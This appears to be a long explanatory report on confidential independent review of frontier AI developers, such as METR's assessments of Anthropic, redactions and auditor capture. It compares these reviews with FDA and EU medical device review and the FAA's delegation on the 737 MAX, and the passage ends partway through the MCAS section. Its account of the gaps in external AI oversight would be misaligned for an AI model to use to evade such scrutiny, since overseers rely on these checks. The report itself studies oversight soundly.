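# Independent review of AI systems without public disclosure of proprietary details

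## What a confidential review is and why frontier AI developers are asked to undergo one

In a confidential review, an outsider examines a company using non-public information and publishes only conclusions, a summary or a redacted report. The reviewer may be a private auditor, a research group or a government examiner. Regulators have relied on such reviews for decades in medical devices, aviation and banking. More recently, researchers, governments and some of the companies themselves have proposed them for frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time.

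Outsiders have good reason not to take a developer's word that its models are safe, but some of the evidence that could show whether they are is too valuable or too dangerous to publish. A confidential review is meant to let independent reviewers examine that evidence without making it public.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict of interest built into the business. The same developer that is racing to make its models more capable and sell them also decides when a model is too risky to release. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Honest staff don't fully solve this, because close-knit teams also talk themselves out of doubts. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so readers should expect them to favour auditing. But they can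 point to cases in which government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems before a model's release and the developers then fixed them.

Confidential review is proposed for information that would do harm if published or that takes an expert to interpret. More disclosure would reduce the need for it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends maximum transparency as the default for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also think that developers should publish more than they do, and that legitimate reasons for secrecy fall far short of explaining the gaps in current reporting.

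A case from 2026 illustrates what a reviewer can add. In August, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had read the private version.

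METR also did a longer study on site at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks there, with a combined effort equal to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks much of the support for this estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have more than Anthropic's word to go on, but they can't trace how METR derived the estimate from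 the evidence.

### The company, the reviewer and those who rely on the result

The company usually wants help as well as a good report. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents its member developers, lists three uses for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm that the company's own tests were sound, test the same safety claims with different methods, and bring expertise the company lacks, for instance in classified fields. Brundage and colleagues also mention commercial reasons, namely hesitant customers, government contracts and evidence for a future lawsuit. But the company wants to limit what information is shared outside it, how much staff time the review takes and how long it delays a release.

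The reviewer wants enough access, information and time to reach a conclusion it can defend, and the freedom to publish it, but it also wants the company to invite it back. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, written after a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that METR's work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected which redactions its staff contested. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The admission is fairly mild, and METR stands by its conclusions, but it is an early sign of auditor capture, which the literature on other industries treats as a persistent danger. Auditor capture is a reviewer's drift towards the interests of the company it reviews, through money, dependence, careers or shared outlook.

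The people who rely on the result want different things from it. An insurer wants comparable data to price a policy. A business customer wants to avoid doing its own investigation, and a defence ministry may want to rule out deliberate deception as well as honest error. Members of the public mostly want to know whether the system is safe, and they are likely to read more into a clean report than the reviewer meant. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap". People believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. The people who rely on the review generally take no part in negotiating the contract between the company and the reviewer.

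### What a developer keeps secret, and why

The Google-supported study *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. The developers worried most about leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering with the model. Five kinds of material come up most often in discussions of outside access.

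| Material | Harm from a leak | Main ground for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | A thief has the model itself, without having paid to develop it | Commercial and security |
| Training data, architecture and training methods | Rivals copy expensive research | Commercial |
| Details of safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests | Attackers learn how to get round them | Security |
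| Results and materials from hazardous tests, for instance on biological weapons | Readers with bad intentions learn what works | Security |
| Incident records | Attackers learn of weaknesses, customers lose privacy, the company loses face | Mixed |

AI developers keep some details secret to protect their investment and others to protect the public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. An evaluator who can see a model's log-probabilities, the numerical scores it assigns to possible next words, may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture, which would interest a competitor. An evaluator who can retrain the model and study its safety filters learns how to make it produce harmful material, which is knowledge a criminal would want.

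The difference between commercial and security secrets matters when deciding what to cut from a report. A company can choose to reveal a commercial secret because it bears the loss itself, but it can't accept the risk of revealing a security secret on behalf of the people a leak would endanger. Even advocates of openness accept this. The Canadian institute defaults to transparency but practises what AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarises as "selective disclosure", in which evaluators withhold chemical, biological and cyber datasets and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. They do this to prevent misuse and to avoid contamination, since a test loses its value once its questions appear in later models' training data.

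Some redactions are hard to classify as either commercial or security-related. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This appears to be a commercial reason, but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast for safety could also consider it a security reason. A reader of the redacted text can't tell how much each reason mattered.

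Companies may also withhold information to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues list damage to a company's reputation among the risks of giving evaluators more access. This is surely a risk for the company, but it is a poor reason for secrecy, and a company can easily cite a more respectable one instead. A reviewer who has read the full text can at least say whether the redactions were reasonable, which Brundage and colleagues regard as a key part of the job.

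### Evaluation, audit, certification and supervision

A confidential review can be an evaluation, an audit, a certification or continuing supervision, though people use these terms loosely. In an evaluation, someone measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is broader. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation has met a standard. In continuing supervision, an examiner stays on the premises or keeps coming back indefinitely.

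A laboratory that measures how hot an electric kettle's handle gets is evaluating the kettle. Someone who checks the maker's safety claims against the factory's test records is auditing. The UL mark on the kettle's base, from the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories, is a certification, and about 22 billion products a year carry the mark. An inspector who visited the factory every month, with power to look at anything, would be supervising the factory.

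Most outside work on frontier AI has been evaluation, mostly of models rather than companies. One argument for going further is that developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. The last objection is the hardest to answer, since a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

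### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Readers of a confidential review can't inspect the evidence, so they have to judge how the review was set up and conducted. They can do most of this by asking five questions.

1. Who chooses and pays the reviewer? Anthropic agreed to work with METR and could have declined. METR took no money for its eleven weeks on site, as Bot Mutiny reports, but it did accept free use of Anthropic's models for the work.
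2. What may the reviewer see? The answer can range from the public product to internal documents, staff and the weights themselves, and it limits how much confidence a conclusion deserves. The AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale for audits, are an attempt to make that confidence explicit.
3. What does the public get to read, and who has the last word on it? In the four-company pilot, participants had no right to approve METR's public report. But each could redact its own non-public information, and until it had approved some of that information for release it could leave the pilot without anyone announcing the fact.
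4. Who checks the reviewer? A careless or captured reviewer can write the same reassuring sentence as a good one. Financial auditors in the United States answer to an oversight board that inspects their work, and frontier AI has no equivalent so far.
5. What follows from a bad finding? In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement. It had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

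### Outside review of AI in late 2026

Outside review of frontier AI remains mostly voluntary, on terms that each company and reviewer settle by contract, and access varies enormously. Brundage and colleagues report that at the start of the year most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and the few with more worked under confidential, one-off agreements. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, whereas METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic a year later. Terms can differ even between the same two parties. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October 2026, drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. The on-site assessment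 that METR published sixteen days later drew on extensive internal data. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and Hurel and colleagues found no widely accepted framework that matches types of test to types of access. State laws and a White House accord have begun to add some pressure. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but with no deadline for the auditor to finish.

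### Why devices, aircraft and banks

Medical devices, aircraft and banks are useful comparisons because reviewers in all three fields routinely see confidential information, and have done so for long enough that their failures are instructive. The fields also differ on each of the five questions. However, reviewers in these fields usually have a settled standard to check against, while the standards for frontier models are still being developed and the methods of measurement are new.

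A European maker of a higher-risk medical device chooses and pays a notified body, a private organisation that a state has designated to assess products. The maker cannot sell the device unless it passes. The notified body works largely from a technical file that the maker has compiled, and the state authority that designated the body checks its work. The public can read a summary of the evidence for the riskiest devices.

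The US Federal Aviation Administration lets an aircraft maker's own employees, who have full access to the designs, make findings on the agency's behalf. The agency oversees their work, but this delegation failed badly on the Boeing 737 MAX. An aircraft can't enter service without a certificate, and the public sees the certificate but little of the reasoning behind it.

A bank must accept the examiners its government regulator sends. They can look at almost anything, and they answer to their agency and, through it, to the legislature. Their conclusions are confidential supervisory information, which even the bank may not disclose without permission. When examiners find a problem, the regulator often demands changes privately while the bank stays open, so customers may never learn that anything was wrong.

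## How medical device reviewers examine secret files and publish a summary

Medical device law specifies which parts of a company's secret file the public may eventually read. In the United States, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews high-risk devices itself and writes the public summary. In Europe, private organizations called notified bodies do most of this work. Both systems have let faulty products through. Europe's best-known failure involved breast implants. An American breast implant shows how the US system handles the same kind of product.

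### From application to public summary

In March 2012 the FDA approved Sientra's silicone gel breast implants. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2012) lists the application as P070004, where 07 means it was filed in 2007, so the process took more than four years. Silicone implants are in class III, the FDA's highest-risk group, and need premarket approval. *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023) describes premarket approval as the most stringent route to the US market, usually requiring clinical evidence of safety and efficacy.

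According to the FDA's *PMA Application Contents*, every copy of an application must include the applicant's trade secrets, and the applicant marks what it considers secret in at least one copy. The applicant describes the device's components and manufacturing process in enough detail for a specialist to judge the quality control. It submits the results of laboratory, animal and human studies, with an individual report form for every trial subject who died or dropped out. It must also list the published studies that bear on the device's safety, whether favourable or not, including any it should have known about. Starting three months after filing, it must report new safety findings while the FDA reviews the application. FDA staff can ask for samples, and they inspect the factory.

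The requirement to submit unfavorable information matters as much as the amount of documentation. Reviewers who work from a file depend on what the company includes, and these rules give the company less freedom to leave things out.

Three federal laws protect what the maker submits. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without authority. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids anyone to reveal trade secrets obtained through the FDA's work. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

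*Confidentiality of data and information in a premarket approval application (PMA) file*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), makes public access depend on the stage of the review. Before a decision, the FDA must not confirm that an application exists unless someone has already made that public. Even then, the data stay secret, though the agency may release a partial summary when the public needs one to discuss a pending issue. Once the FDA approves or refuses the device, it must publish a detailed summary of the evidence behind the decision. Correspondence, study protocols and complaint reports also become available, with trade secrets and patients' private details removed. Manufacturing methods, quality-control procedures and exact formulas normally stay secret permanently.

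The device maker marks what it believes to be secret, but the FDA decides whether the claim is valid. This differs greatly from METR's work at Anthropic, where the company under review made the redactions.

FDA staff write the public summary under fixed headings. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness (SSED) Template* calls for a balanced account of the evidence, "both positive and negative", and allows only claims that the clinical results support. For each laboratory test, staff give the purpose, the pass mark and the result, leaving out any trade secret in the pass mark. For the clinical trial, they report how many patients enrolled and how many remained at the end, every adverse effect with its frequency, and the cause of any device failure. They also report how many investigators had a financial interest in the outcome, and whether those interests cast doubt on the data. If the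 agency overrules its advisory panel of outside experts, staff must explain why in the summary.

A surgeon can therefore compare complication rates without learning the recipe for the gel. The maker has some influence over the published summary, since the FDA advises applicants that it can base its summary on theirs if theirs is well prepared.

A bad finding keeps the device off the market. The FDA explains in training slides that a "not approvable" letter lists the deficiencies the maker would have to fix, and that the device also cannot be sold until the agency confirms that the factory meets its standards. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review from 2012, reports that the FDA approved 78 per cent of the original premarket applications it evaluated from 2003 to 2007. A company that expects a refusal can withdraw its application, and then the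 FDA issues no order and does not have to publish a summary. The National Center for Health Research, an advocacy group, has asked the agency to publish how many applications it denies and how many makers withdraw before a denial.

Device makers pay the FDA a fee for each application, and in return the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry. The same group objects that the latest draft of these goals includes none for safety or effectiveness. FDA reviewers are public employees and have no clients to lose, but they still face some pressure from the companies they review.

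### What approval misses

Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports on a study of 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35 per cent had undergone a serious recall, typically about two and a half years after approval. The main trials had followed patients for a median of only six to nine months. Most recalls had causes that predated the device's sale, often a design flaw, so the fault was usually present during the FDA's review.

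A recall doesn't mean that the reviewers were careless. It can be a correction rather than a withdrawal from the market, and some faults only appear after thousands of people have used a device for years. The researchers found few features of the devices or their trials that consistently predicted a recall. They concluded that the FDA needs better surveillance after approval. This is probably right, because even full access to a company's files can't give reviewers data that nobody has collected yet.

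### Secrets that the maker itself never sees

Some confidential information about a device belongs to the maker's suppliers. For example, a chemical company may sell a maker plastic without revealing the formula, which the FDA needs to judge whether the device is safe. The supplier can give the FDA this information in a device master file. It sends the file directly to the agency and gives the maker a letter authorising the FDA to consult it. The maker includes the letter in its own application and never sees the file.

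The FDA's *Device Master Files* explains that suppliers use these files for materials, packaging, sterilisation methods, factory procedures and study data. FDA staff may inspect the supplier's premises as well as read its file. A supplier can't withdraw its permission after the agency has relied on the file to approve a device. It should warn its customers before it changes its process, because they could end up selling a device that differs from the one the FDA approved.

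Under this arrangement, the maker's application can suffer from gaps in a file the maker isn't allowed to read. But the arrangement solves a problem that also arises in AI, where one company often builds a product on another company's model. A reviewer could examine the model developer's confidential safety evidence without the product company having to see it.

### The lighter route and its private reviewers

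Most devices go through the 510(k) route instead of premarket approval. Their makers must show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Miller and colleagues put the number of 510(k) reviews at about 3,000 a year, or 99 per cent of device reviews. The FDA takes 82 days on average to review a traditional 510(k), compared with 181 for premarket approval. The public usually gets a short summary that the maker wrote.

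Critics worry that a long chain of small changes can end in a device very unlike the original. The older device may also have been faulty. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS, 2023) describes a study of 156 devices that reached the market by this route and later had a class I recall, the most serious kind. About 44 per cent had relied on an earlier device that also had a class I recall. The figure is worrying, but it would be more informative alongside the equivalent figure for devices that were never recalled.

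Recalls alone don't show whether the lighter 510(k) review works better or worse than the stricter premarket approval. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that 97 per cent of recalled devices had come through the 510(k) route, which is about the same as its share of the market. Devices with premarket approval had 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall, but they are more dangerous products to begin with.

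Since a 1997 law, makers of some low- and moderate-risk devices have been able to send a 510(k) application to an accredited private reviewer first. The FDA's *510(k) Third Party Review Program* sets out the terms. The maker pays the reviewer and owes the FDA no fee. The reviewer applies the FDA's criteria and makes a recommendation, and the FDA aims to make the final decision within 30 days. About half of all 510(k) applications are eligible, but few makers use the option. Miller and colleagues, who would like the programme to grow, report that its share fell from 9.3 per cent in 2008 to 2.4 per cent in 2020.

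The FDA accepted 235 applications through private reviewers between October 2022 and December 2025, according to its *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*. Two firms handled at least 220 of them. The reviewers had given favourable recommendations for all 215 applications that reached an outcome.

| Outcome at the FDA | Applications |
|---|---|
| Cleared as substantially equivalent | 187 |
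| Found not substantially equivalent | 7 |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | 16 |
| Deleted or other | 5 |

The private reviewers' perfect record of favourable recommendations could reflect leniency, since the makers pay them. It could also reflect the fact that reviewers tell makers about gaps, which the makers fix before the file goes to the FDA. The figures don't include the number of weak applications that stopped at that stage, so they can't be used to measure how much of the record reflects leniency. The FDA asked for more information about once for every four applications, which suggests that its own check still serves a purpose.

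That check has also been the programme's main problem, because FDA staff often didn't trust the quality of the private reviewers' work and repeated it, which wiped out the time savings. In a 2018 plan, the FDA aimed to make this repetition unnecessary for at least 85 per cent of files by the end of the 2021 financial year. The FDA also described a disadvantage in the plan that training can't fully overcome. The agency's own reviewers can look up the confidential history of similar devices, but private reviewers can't, because the FDA may not share other companies' secrets with them. The best it could offer them was a library of redacted reviews. Miller and colleagues report that repeat reviews became more common during the pandemic. Ending routine repeats is still an objective in the FDA's draft agreement with industry for 2028 to 2032.

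The FDA (2021) withdrew the accreditation of one private reviewer, the Florida company Accelerated Device Approval Services, after finding that it had forged the signature of its supposed final reviewer on 31 submissions. The agency tracked down the man of that name, a German industry veteran, who said he had never worked for the company. The company had also told a client that an FDA reviewer wanted changes to the client's application, months before it sent the application to the FDA. It blamed a misunderstanding, but the agency's chief scientist rejected this explanation after reading the emails. The company had been accredited for three years. Its withdrawal is the only one listed in the FDA's *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status*.

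### The implants that TÜV Rheinland never tested

In the American programme a government agency still makes the decision, whereas in Europe a certificate from a notified body is enough for a maker to sell its device. The maker can choose any notified body with the right competence, in any member state, and the certificate is valid across the European Union. Notified bodies therefore compete for fees from the companies they assess. In an Indian field experiment, this arrangement led pollution auditors to report too favourably.

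Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, was once among the world's largest makers of breast implants. In 1997 it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design documents, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel, and audited PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 its auditors visited the factory eight times, always by appointment. They never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

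PIP was filling most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone that no regulator had approved. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted to police that he had told staff to hide the evidence from the auditors. This was easy because PIP knew when the auditors were coming.

Surgeons were the first to notice that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often, and they reported it. In March 2010, inspectors from the French medical products agency found the unapproved silicone at the factory. The agency took the implants off the market, and PIP went into liquidation. By then, roughly 300,000 or more women in dozens of countries had received the implants. In 2013, a court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison for aggravated fraud.

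An FDA investigator had inspected PIP's French factory a decade earlier, in 2000, when the company wanted to keep selling saline implants in the United States. The agency then sent Mas a warning letter about a series of manufacturing faults. The inspection shows that a reviewer who went to the same factory and looked at how PIP made its products could find many problems. It didn't concern the silicone gel, though, so it doesn't prove that the FDA would have caught the fraud.

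### What the courts required of a notified body

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what European law had required of the notified body.

The EU court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a maker's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that the notified body's role was to protect patients, but left the conditions for its liability to them to national law.

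This ruling leaves a gap, because a reviewer must investigate once it has grounds for suspicion but will seldom find any if it reads only what the company prepares. A contrary ruling would also have been a problem, because it would have imposed duties that the European legislators hadn't written into the directive then in force.

The German court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle owe damages for breaching its duties. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company has always said that PIP deceived it too. That is true, but the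 dispute was about whether the company should have been harder to deceive.

### A hip that did not exist

In October 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* published a test of how hard it was to get a bad device certified. Reporters posed as employees of an invented company and approached notified bodies with a dossier for an imaginary metal-on-metal hip implant. They modelled the hip on an implant that its maker recalled in 2010 after too many failures, and the dossier included data pointing to dangerous amounts of metal in the body. A Czech notified body was still prepared to certify the design. A representative of a Slovak notified body told the reporters that it was on the side of the manufacturers rather than the patients.

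The reporters stopped before obtaining a certificate, and they had too few encounters to establish how the average notified body behaved. But the average matters less because a certificate from any notified body gave access to the entire European market, so a maker with a bad product needed to find only one lenient body.

### Europe's repairs and their price

The European Union adopted a new Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and began to apply it in 2021. Several of its provisions address specific problems from the PIP case. A notified body must audit a maker without warning at least once every five years, in addition to its regular audits, and check that devices from the production line match the approved file. A lead auditor may not normally audit the same maker for more than three years in a row. A maker can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose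 earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused.

The regulation also tightened supervision of the reviewers. Before a national authority designates a notified body, experts from the European Commission and other member states help assess it, which makes it harder for a lenient government to approve a lax reviewer. For implants and class III devices, the maker must write a public summary of safety and clinical performance, which the notified body validates. The American summary is similar, but a government agency writes it.

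A case from 2015 suggests that factory inspections are worthwhile. European authorities had already begun to press for tougher audits when TÜV SÜD, another German notified body, inspected the Brazilian plant of the implant maker Silimed. It found particles on the surface of some devices and suspended the company's certificates. Silimed also made the implants that Sientra sold in the United States, and Sientra stopped selling them while it investigated. The FDA's long review of the file hadn't protected Sientra's customers from a possible production fault three years later.

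The main objection to the new rules is that they are slow and expensive. Fewer notified bodies qualified under them, and those that did had to reassess thousands of older devices. Makers warned that they would drop products with small markets, including some for children, because a new certificate would cost more than the profit. Because of the risk of shortages, the EU extended its deadlines in 2023, to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and 2028 for many others.

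In December 2025 the European Commission went further by proposing a revision of the regulation to cut costs and delays. Among other changes, it would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. The European Parliament and the member states must both agree before such a proposal becomes law. Patients do lose when a useful device disappears, so the complaint deserves an answer. But the PIP case is a reason to reduce paperwork before reducing the number of factory visits.

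### Approving updates before they exist

In all these routes, reviewers assume that a device will stay much as they saw it, which is a poor assumption for software that its maker keeps retraining. Brundage and colleagues have the same worry about audits of frontier models. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA a partial solution, the predetermined change control plan. In its application, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews them with the device. If a later update stays within the plan, the maker can release it without a new application.

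In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks the maker to describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for making them, and assess their benefits and risks, both individually and together. The protocol includes the data the maker will use, how it will retrain the model, and what performance an update must achieve before release. For example, the maker of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more bleeds than the old one. If the company wanted the software to detect tumours as well, it would normally have to go back to the FDA.

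Under the plan, the reviewer examines less of the product itself and more of the company's procedure for updating it. The company's own staff then judge whether each update meets the agreed test. Aviation regulators delegate such judgments to company staff on a far larger scale. The plan works best for a device with a narrow purpose and a measurable error rate. A frontier AI developer would find it harder to write one, because a more capable model may do things that nobody thought to test for.

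### The five questions for each route

| Question | US premarket approval | US 510(k) | European notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the reviewer? | The law assigns the FDA, and the maker pays the agency a fee | The same, unless the maker hires an accredited private reviewer | The maker chooses and pays |
| What may the reviewer see? | The full file with its trade secrets, suppliers' master files and the factory | Evidence of equivalence to an older device; private reviewers can't see the FDA's confidential records | The technical file and quality system, and since the new regulation also the factory without warning |
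| What does the public get? | A detailed summary by the FDA, with negative results | Usually a short summary by the maker | For implants and class III devices, a summary by the maker that the notified body has validated |
| Who checks the reviewer? | Congress and the courts | The FDA audits private reviewers and makes the final decision itself | The national authority, with joint assessment teams from other states and the Commission |
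| What follows from a bad finding? | The maker can't sell the device | The maker can't sell the device unless it shows equivalence or succeeds by another route | The maker gets no certificate, or loses the one it has; it may try another body but must disclose the refusal |

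## How aircraft makers' own staff approve designs for the regulator, and how this failed on the 737 MAX

In American aviation, a manufacturer's own employees often review its aircraft, whereas European makers of medical devices pay an outside firm to review their products. In 2018, four US aircraft manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

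Boeing's staff approved much of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered flight control software that most pilots hadn't known about before the first crash.

After the crashes, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others. Its Democratic staff drew on them to write *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an unusually detailed report that quotes many internal emails and harshly criticizes both Boeing and the FAA. Two leading Republicans on the committee had been milder a few months earlier. In a statement that the trade newspaper AJOT published, they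 said the FAA had followed its process, but on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-examine.

### How a company comes to act for the regulator

The FAA issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, a production certificate for its manufacture, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft that matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The MAX needed only an amended type certificate because it was a new version of a model the FAA first certified in 1967.

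Congress first allowed the aviation regulator to delegate this work in the 1920s. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers, some company employees and some independent consultants, and each had a regular contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA adopted the present rules (14 CFR part 183, subpart D), which let it authorise a whole organisation. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009.

The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, by an expert panel that later reviewed Boeing, explains the rules. The company is the ODA holder, and the ODA unit is an identifiable group of its employees who do the delegated work. These unit members, called authorized representatives in older documents, may approve designs, witness tests, inspect aircraft and issue certificates, each within the limits of their own authorisation.

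Suppose Boeing designs a new wing bracket. It first submits a plan that lists the safety rules the bracket must meet and how Boeing will show that the bracket meets them. The FAA decides which compliance findings to make itself and which to delegate. A Boeing engineer then does the calculations and tests. If the FAA has delegated the finding, a unit member, also from Boeing, checks that work against the rules and approves it on the agency's behalf. The FAA is supposed to review the unit's work according to the risk before it certifies the whole design.

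A unit member performing a delegated function is legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Boeing must give its unit members enough authority to do the work and protect them from interference and conflicting duties. But Boeing also pays their salaries and supervises them.

The FAA meant to delegate approval of well-understood, low-risk designs and stay directly involved in anything novel or critical to safety. It remains responsible for the final decision. It can remove a unit member who performs badly but seldom does. In a case from before the ODA, the agency became concerned about an engineer's work in 1997 but did not end his appointment until 2001.

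### Why the FAA delegates

The House committee gives expertise and capacity as the main reasons for delegation. A manufacturer's engineers know its products in detail, and aircraft have become more complex. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. The FAA has too few staff to do all the safety reviews itself (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

Delegation also lets design secrets stay inside the company, an advantage the official case for it doesn't mention. A unit member at Boeing can ask the colleague who ran a test to show them the raw data, whereas a European notified body depends largely on the maker's file. It's hard to give a reviewer better access than this.

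The safety record also seemed to support the arrangement. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. This shows that flying can be very safe even with extensive delegation, though pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers deserve part of the credit. The committee thinks this record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

### MCAS from the simulator to the crashes

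The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally. On the Indonesian flight, operated by Lion Air, it activated more than 20 times.

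The House committee's evidence allows a comparison of what people at Boeing knew with what reached the FAA.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and calls the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared this |
| June 2013 | Staff decide to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a unit member agrees | No evidence that the unit member told the agency |
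| December 2015 | A unit member asks whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS | Not passed on |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS | Flight-test staff know, but the offices for certification and pilot training don't |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a unit member raises concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings | Not passed on |
| March 2017 | Boeing receives the amended type certificate | The agency certifies the aircraft |
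| August 2017 | Boeing finds that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors doesn't work on most of the fleet, and a unit member agrees to leave the repair until 2020 | Not told until after the first crash |

Between 2015 and 2018, the simulator result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents on MCAS's requirements, and at least four unit members knew about it. The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond to this kind of event within four seconds. One slow response in a simulator doesn't establish how long pilots usually take, but this was a professional test pilot, and an ordinary crew facing several alarms at once could well have been slower. Boeing told the committee that it had found no record of sharing these documents with the FAA. It also said that it hadn't been required to share them, and the committee accepts this.

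The March 2016 redesign let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the limit on each movement of the stabiliser from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing then failed to redo its analysis of single and multiple component failures. Within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA's training office to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the office agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee couldn't determine whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

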